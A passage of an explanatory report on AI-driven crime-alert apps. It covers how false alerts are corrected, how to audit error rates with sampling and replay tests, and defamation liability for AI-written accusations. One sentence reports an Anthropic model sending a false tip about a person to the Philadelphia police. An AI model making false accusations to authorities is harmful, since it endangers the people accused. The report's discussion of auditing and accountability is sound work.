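In the Colorado Hometown Weekly article that Firehouse republished, Fiesler warned that a correction won't reach everyone who saw the original post, even if the person who first shared it posts the correction too. KBIA reported that alerts often spread on social media before police can correct them. The app's share button could post a link instead of a picture, so that anyone who opened the link on Facebook after a correction would see the corrected version. People will still take screenshots, which is one more reason to put "Unconfirmed" in the first line.

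CrimeRadar drops incidents after two weeks, so no correction of the false Orange Town Hall report remains for anyone who later finds a copy on social media. But a permanent public page about a false accusation could harm the accused person again. For an alert about a person, the public record should give the date, the type of error and the correction, but leave out the name, the exact place and the original accusation. The company can keep the full version privately. The correction should go only to people who received the accusation, so that it doesn't spread the accusation further.

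### When users vote an alert away

CrimeRadar also removes an alert automatically if enough users give it negative feedback. Users can comment separately on whether the summary is accurate and whether the reported activity is real, according to the Athol Daily News.

Relying on negative feedback to correct a false alert is fast and costs the company almost nothing. It seems to have worked in Mount Vernon, probably because many people could quickly find out that the school was safe. But the feedback is also crowd-sourced and unverified, with the same weaknesses as the reports behind the alert.

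Most people who receive an alert don't know whether it is true. The article doesn't report how many negative votes CrimeRadar requires to remove an incident, but suppose an app requires ten, and one in 1,000 recipients votes against any alert simply because they heard nothing. Whether an alert stayed up would then depend on how many people received it rather than on whether it was true. An alert sent to 16,000 phones would get 16 such votes and disappear, even if there had been a real shooting, while a false alert sent to 2,000 phones in a small town would get two and stay up.

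Using the share of recipients who vote against an alert would correct for the size of the audience, but not for what the voters know. It would also do nothing about false alerts that draw no feedback, like the one about Orange Town Hall. People can also vote dishonestly, as when a bar owner asks 20 friends to vote against an accurate report of a fight.

CrimeRadar's two questions should therefore lead to different actions. Anyone, even in another state, can check whether a summary matches the recording by listening to it. If several users report a mismatch, the software can pause the alert and send the recording to a reviewer. Only a few people can know whether the event is real, so the app should ask those who vote "not real" how they know. When the training exercise in Frederick set off a false fire alert, one person writing from inside the building had better evidence than hundreds of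 people across town who couldn't see any smoke.

Votes should also never silently remove an alert. While a reviewer looks into it, the app can stop sending the alert and mark it "disputed." The reviewer can then restore it or send a correction to everyone who received it. If the danger could still be going on, pausing a true warning could put people at risk, so the app should keep sending the alert, marked as disputed, until the reviewer has checked it, which should take minutes.

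Requests from public agencies to change or remove an alert deserve more weight than users' votes, because an agency can often check its own records. But the public record should show that the agency asked for the change and what reason it gave. Otherwise a police department could have an accurate but embarrassing alert removed, and residents could not tell it from a false one.

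## Auditing a system and assigning responsibility

A public record of corrections covers only the mistakes that somebody noticed. To find out how often a service is wrong, an auditor also has to check alerts that nobody complained about and reports that never became alerts.

### What to measure

Suppose a service sends 10,000 alerts in a day, and an auditor somehow learns the truth about every one of them.

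| Type of alert | Sent | True | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nosebleeds and other minor calls | 9,000 | 8,910 | 99% |
| Fires and crashes | 950 | 903 | 95% |
| Shootings | 50 | 15 | 30% |
| All alerts | 10,000 | 9,828 | 98.3% |

The company could truthfully advertise that 98 percent of its alerts are true, although 70 percent of its shooting alerts are false. The overall figure could also lead its engineers to fix the wrong problem. Eliminating all 35 false shooting alerts would raise that figure by about 0.35 points, while cutting the error rate for minor calls from 1 percent to 0.5 percent would raise it by about 0.45 points. The auditor should therefore report accuracy separately for each type of alert.

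The share of alerts that were true doesn't account for missed events, so the auditor also needs the share of real events that the service sent alerts about. If there were 20 shootings that day and the service sent alerts about 15 of them, that share is 75 percent. An alert that arrives after the danger has passed should count as a miss, so the auditor needs to set a deadline, such as ten minutes after the first report.

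To check calibration, the auditor groups claims by the probability the system gave them and counts how many in each group were real. If the system rated 200 claims at 24 percent, about 48 should be real. Chance could easily move that count to anywhere from 36 to 60, but a count of 12 would mean the system is badly overconfident. The auditor also has to include claims that the service withheld. Suppose the service's threshold for reporting a claim is 10 percent. If 15 percent of the claims rated at 5 percent turn out to be real, the service is withholding claims that should have met its threshold.

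Auditors should measure correction time from when the alert goes out, not from when the company learns of the mistake. Anthropic took 72 days to find its model's false tip to the Philadelphia police and nine more to tell them, so measuring from discovery would give nine days instead of 81. The figures should also include false alerts that nobody corrected. If a company corrects four of its ten false alerts, after 5, 10, 15 and 20 minutes, the median for those four is 12.5 minutes, but that leaves out the six it never corrected.

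An auditor should count how many people received each alert, as well as the number of alerts. Citizen's 2021 notification about its search for the wrong man went to almost 850,000 people. If a service sent one false alert to 850,000 people and 999 true alerts to 1,000 people each, 46 percent of the notifications people received would be false, even though only 0.1 percent of the alerts were.

The auditor should repeat these measurements for each neighborhood and for each group of people that the alerts describe, since both reports and models can be biased. Small samples make this difficult. Suppose 10 percent of alerts are false in one neighborhood and 20 percent in another. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, an auditor needs to check about 200 alerts from each, and a quiet neighborhood might take a year to produce that many. Combining similar neighborhoods helps by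 making the sample larger. Reporting "no significant difference" after checking 30 alerts would reassure people without good reason.

### What 300 clean checks prove

Few auditors can check every alert, so most will take a random sample. Suppose they check 300 alerts and all of them are true. If 1 percent of the service's alerts were false, a sample of 300 would still contain no false ones about 5 percent of the time, because 0.99^300 is about 0.049. The auditor can therefore be 95 percent confident only that the false-alarm rate is below about 1 percent. If the service sends 10,000 alerts a day, about 100 of them could still be false.

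Statisticians call this the rule of three. If p is the share of alerts that are false, the chance of n clean checks in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the highest value of p that still fits the result is about 3 ÷ n.

| Checks without a false alarm | Highest likely false-alarm rate | False alerts a day, out of 10,000 |
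|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

These are upper limits, and the true number could be zero. A single false alarm among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6 percent. The rule also assumes that the system stays the same, so a company that switches to a new model has to start counting again.

A random sample is bad at finding rare, grave errors. If 50 of 10,000 alerts mention a shooting, a random sample of 300 would include one or two of them on average, and more than a fifth of such samples would include none. It makes more sense to check every alert that mentions a shooting or describes a person, and to sample the rest. The auditor can still calculate an overall error rate by weighting the rate for each type of alert by the number sent.

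### A replay test

Auditors can use a replay test to find rare mistakes without waiting for them to happen. They feed the system recordings and posts from past incidents, in their original order and at their original speed, and compare its decisions with what happened. The system sends nothing to the public during the test. Its clock must show the original date, and its web search must exclude anything published later, or it could look up the outcome.

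The auditor then adds material that has fooled alert systems before. The numbers in this table are suggestions.

| Material | How to prepare it | The system fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Drills | 300 recordings of training exercises, some mixed with traffic from a main channel | It pushes any of them as a real emergency |
| Old posts | 300 genuine posts about past events, copied with a new date | It pushes any of them as current |
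| Calls from elsewhere | 300 dispatches from other counties, mixed into the local audio | It puts any of them on the local map |
| Copied rumors | 100 false claims, each rewritten 20 ways and posted from 20 accounts | It gives the copies more weight than one report |
| Changed descriptions | 500 pairs of reports about the same act that differ only in the person's race, religion or another trait | Its decisions or wording favor one version more than chance would explain |
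| Real emergencies | 300 confirmed events, including some with only one or two reports | It catches fewer than 90 percent in time, overall or in any type of neighborhood |

The tests need to include real emergencies, because a system that never sent an alert would pass all the others. They should also include a few drills in which somebody really gets hurt, with the right answer changed accordingly.

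Allowing no mistakes in 300 drills is strict, because a system that wrongly pushed one drill in 1,000 would fail the test about a quarter of the time. But the company can fix the cause and try again with new recordings, and the alternative is to let the public find the mistake.

Auditors have plenty of source material for test cases, including the training traffic that KD0FEO wrote about and the dispatches from other counties that ABC 17 News listed. Well-known cases aren't enough on their own, because CrimeRadar's software may by now recognize "Shop with a Cop" and still mishear the next unusual phrase. A language model's training data may also include the case. The auditor should change the names, places and wording, and keep the final set of cases secret from the company.

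If a service's alerts about Black men are false more often than its other alerts, the callers, the summarizer or both could be responsible, and everyday alerts can't show which. The reports in each test pair differ only in the description, so a consistent difference in the results must come from the system.

A model can answer the same question differently each time, so a few pairs will differ by chance. Suppose the system treats both versions alike in 480 of the 500 pairs and sends an alert for only one version in the other 20. If the man's race made no difference, those 20 alerts should split roughly evenly. If the system sent 16 of them when the man was Black and four when he was white, it would fail, because chance would produce a split at least that uneven only about 1 percent of the time. The auditor should also read the paired alerts side by side, since a system can send both and still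 write "walking" in one and "lurking" in the other.

The auditor chooses how many drills to include in a replay test, and a real week has far fewer, so the share of true alerts in the test does not measure the service's everyday accuracy.

### When nobody knows what happened

Every measurement so far depends on knowing what happened, and police records, the obvious source, are incomplete. The City of Moorhead, Minnesota, warns on its *Crime Map* that new incidents may not appear immediately and that some never will, because of privacy laws or ongoing investigations. An auditor who treated every unmatched alert as false would count some real incidents as false alarms.

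Police records also depend on who complains. On one block in Harlem, according to Vo, a handful of new residents filed thousands of noise complaints over three years. The police then started breaking up the domino games of a man who had lived there for more than 40 years. If a noise app checked its alerts against those complaints, its alerts about the block would look very accurate.

The app's own reports can also get into police records. Vo writes that more than 2,600 police departments have special access to Ring's Neighbors and receive alerts about posts that describe supposed crimes. If an officer opens a case because of a post, that case can later seem to confirm the post. The auditor needs to know how each police record began, and should count one that began with the app as confirmation only if officers found something themselves.

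An alert that police call "unfounded" may still have been true. KBIA reported that CrimeRadar's "shots fired" alert in Marion County, Ohio, "proved unfounded." Officers may have found no casings, damage or witnesses, which is quite possible after someone fires into the air and drives away. An auditor should count such an alert as false only if there is evidence of another explanation, such as burnt fireworks.

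When alerts remain unresolved, the auditor should report how many. Suppose that out of 100 alerts, 60 were true, ten were false and 30 remain unresolved. The share of true alerts is then between 60 and 90 percent. Leaving out the unresolved alerts gives a single figure of 86 percent, but this assumes that they were true as often as the resolved ones.

Checking whether an alert matches its source, such as a radio recording, is much easier than checking whether the alert is true. The auditor should report the two results separately, because a summary can accurately repeat a caller who was mistaken. Separate results also distinguish the errors a company can fix by itself from those that started with the public.

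Misses are the hardest to count, since some events are on nobody's list. An auditor with two lists can estimate how many events are missing from both. In a hypothetical city, police recorded 40 shootings in which someone was hurt, hospitals recorded 30, and 24 were on both lists. Hospitals recorded 60 percent of the shootings that the police knew about. If they also recorded 60 percent of all shootings in which someone was hurt, the total was 30 ÷ 0.6, or 50. The two lists together contain 46, so about four are on neither. This works only if being on one list doesn't make a shooting more likely to be on the other. If hospitals call the police about gunshot wounds, the lists overlap more and the estimate is too low.

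### No published error rates

Citizen, Nextdoor, samdesk and CrimeRadar do not appear to have published an error rate for their alerts. CrimeRadar described its checks to the Athol Daily News but gave no figure for how often its alerts are still wrong, and a list of safeguards can't replace that figure. Google has published an error rate for Android's earthquake alerts, though earthquakes are easier to confirm than crimes.

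Outsiders could fill part of the gap. CrimeRadar lists about 60 incidents a day around Longmont, Colorado, so someone who saved them all for two weeks would have about 840. Comparing them with the recordings would take 42 hours at three minutes each. A local newspaper or a university class could do this and publish the first real error rate for one area, measuring how often the summaries misstate the audio. Checking whether the events happened would require help from the police and fire departments.

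### Section 230 and text written by AI

A person who posts a false accusation can be liable for it. In FOX 9's *How accusing people of crimes on Facebook can get you sued*, a Minnesota defamation lawyer says this is true even if the person meant well. In the United States, the company that carries the post usually isn't liable, because Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. If a neighbor falsely writes on Nextdoor that a man broke into a car, the man can sue the neighbor but generally not Nextdoor.

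The protection doesn't cover information that the company itself helped to create, and a summarizer writes new sentences. No dispatcher reported the "murder vehicle accident" that 404 Media described, so it is hard to see who other than Citizen could have added the word "murder."

A company could reply that its software only condenses what other people said, much as a search engine shows a few lines from a website. That argument is strongest when the false part came from a user. If the woman on Alder Street had written that the man in the hoodie fired a gun, and the software had copied her sentence, she would be the source of the accusation. But the software added the word "fleeing" and put it next to "shots fired." A court might therefore need to go through an alert claim by claim, and the company could show where each claim came from only if it had kept its sources.

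Several lawyers think the companies will lose this argument. The Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), a discussion with the law professor Eugene Volokh, covers why Section 230 doesn't protect AI-generated content. Baughman reaches the same conclusion in *Defamation by chatbot*, but she represents a man who is suing Google over such content. Google lost a similar case in Germany in June 2026, when no American court had yet decided the question, according to TechHelp's *A court just ruled Google liable for false AI claims*.

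*Jury Verdicts Against Meta, Google Tee up Fight Over Tech Liability Shield* (Jones, 2026) reports that juries in California and New Mexico awarded more than $381 million against Meta and Google over harm to children. The plaintiffs got around Section 230 by suing over the platforms' design instead of users' posts. Someone harmed by a false alert might similarly sue over a company's decision to let software publish accusations without review. Nobody knows whether that would work, because the harm from a false alert comes from its words.

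### The CrimeRadar complaint and the suits against Google

The dispute in Park Rapids, Minnesota, over CrimeRadar's "sex crime" label is the closest an AI crime app has come to a test in court, but news reports don't show that the man has filed a lawsuit. He complained to the state attorney general and, according to Ground News, demanded that the company remove the alert within 72 hours. In mid-June 2026 he was still struggling to find a lawyer and was using the chatbot Claude to prepare his case.

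If he sues, he will have to show that readers would understand the alert to be about him. That could be difficult if the alert gives only a place and an offense, though people who saw the police arrive might recognize him. Otherwise, his case may be easier than a celebrity's, because private people can generally win by proving carelessness. Public figures have to prove "actual malice," meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true.

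Google faces several suits over its AI products. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, noticed in late 2024 that customers were canceling contracts. They had read in Google search results that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state attorney general, but the government had never sued it, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*. Wolf River sued in March 2025. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) reported that a federal judge sent the case back to state court in January 2026 because Google had asked too late to move it to federal court. Wolf River can calculate its losses from the canceled contracts, but a man who is afraid to walk his dog has no such losses to calculate.

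The activist Robby Starbuck sued Google in Delaware over 22 statements that its AI allegedly made about him between August and October 2025, including false claims of sexual assault and criminal convictions. On July 24, 2026, the judge refused to dismiss the case (*Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Adams, 2026). At that stage, a Delaware court has to accept Starbuck's factual claims and ask only whether he could possibly succeed, so the ruling doesn't settle whether Google is liable. Google had also agreed, for its motion only, to assume that AI output can be defamatory, and the opinion doesn't discuss Section 230.

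The opinion is still useful to alert services, especially on disclaimers. Google argued that its warnings about accuracy should have kept any reasonable person from believing the statements. Adams deferred the question because the court didn't know what the warnings said, how prominent they were or who had seen them. In an earlier Georgia case, *Walters v. OpenAI*, OpenAI won partly because it had evidence that the user saw its disclaimers. CrimeRadar's disclaimer appears after the user opens the alert, so by that reasoning it may offer little protection when a reader saw only the notification.

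Ignoring a complaint can also count against a company. Starbuck says Google's legal department received two letters from him before the AI made any of the 22 statements. Adams held that Starbuck may be able to use the letters to show that Google knew about the problem and did nothing. A company that receives a demand like the one from Park Rapids should therefore record when it arrived, who read it and what they did.

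A public figure also has to prove that the particular people at a company who were responsible for the publication acted with actual malice. Adams noted that little case law applies this rule to AI. The rule will be especially hard to apply to a service whose software publishes alerts before any employee sees them.

Starbuck will eventually have to prove that other people received the false statements, and part of his evidence is the AI's own output, which included the statement that 2,843,917 users had received falsehoods about him from it. Adams accepted this as possible for now. Someone suing an alert app would have much better evidence, because the company needs a list of recipients to send corrections.

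German publishers have won a ruling against Google. Its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, had confused the publisher Verlagshaus24 and a subsidiary with other companies and linked them to dubious business practices. A Munich court ordered Google to remove the statements or pay a fine, according to *Google found responsible for AI-generated search results*. ASIS International (2026) reports that Google didn't correct the information after the publishers sent a cease-and-desist letter. The ruling is preliminary (Belanger, 2026, *Nobody needs AI to search the Internet*) and doesn't bind American courts.

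AI defamation claims are still rare. Reason's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* counts the two lawsuits as the eighth and ninth in American courts.

### Who should answer for an alert

Defamation law doesn't cover most bad alerts. CrimeRadar's false report of a shooting in Columbia, Missouri, frightened people but didn't accuse any identifiable person, so probably nobody could sue for defamation. Failing to report a wildfire doesn't defame anyone either. For these errors, a company's own rules and an outside audit matter more than the threat of a lawsuit.

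It is easy to lose track of who is responsible when several companies handle one alert. For example, samdesk may write a warning based on an old post, which Nextdoor then shows to its members. Their contract should state which company checks the post's date, which sends corrections and which keeps records. Nextdoor should be accountable to its members whatever the contract says, because they see the alert in its app and may never have heard of samdesk.

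Each company should make one named person responsible for the alert thresholds, with the authority to turn off any type of alert that fails its audit. That person's pay shouldn't depend on the app's growth, given how Citizen's chief executive overrode the company's rules during the 2021 manhunt. The company should share the audit results with its board and the public.

In July 2026, Delaware officials proposed a legal structure that would give corporate personhood to firms that run autonomously, according to Claims Journal (2026). This may make it harder to find a responsible person. If such a firm ran an alert app, the victim of a false accusation could sue it, but would collect damages only if the firm had money or insurance. A state that allows these firms could require them to carry insurance and to name a human who can stop their alerts at any hour.
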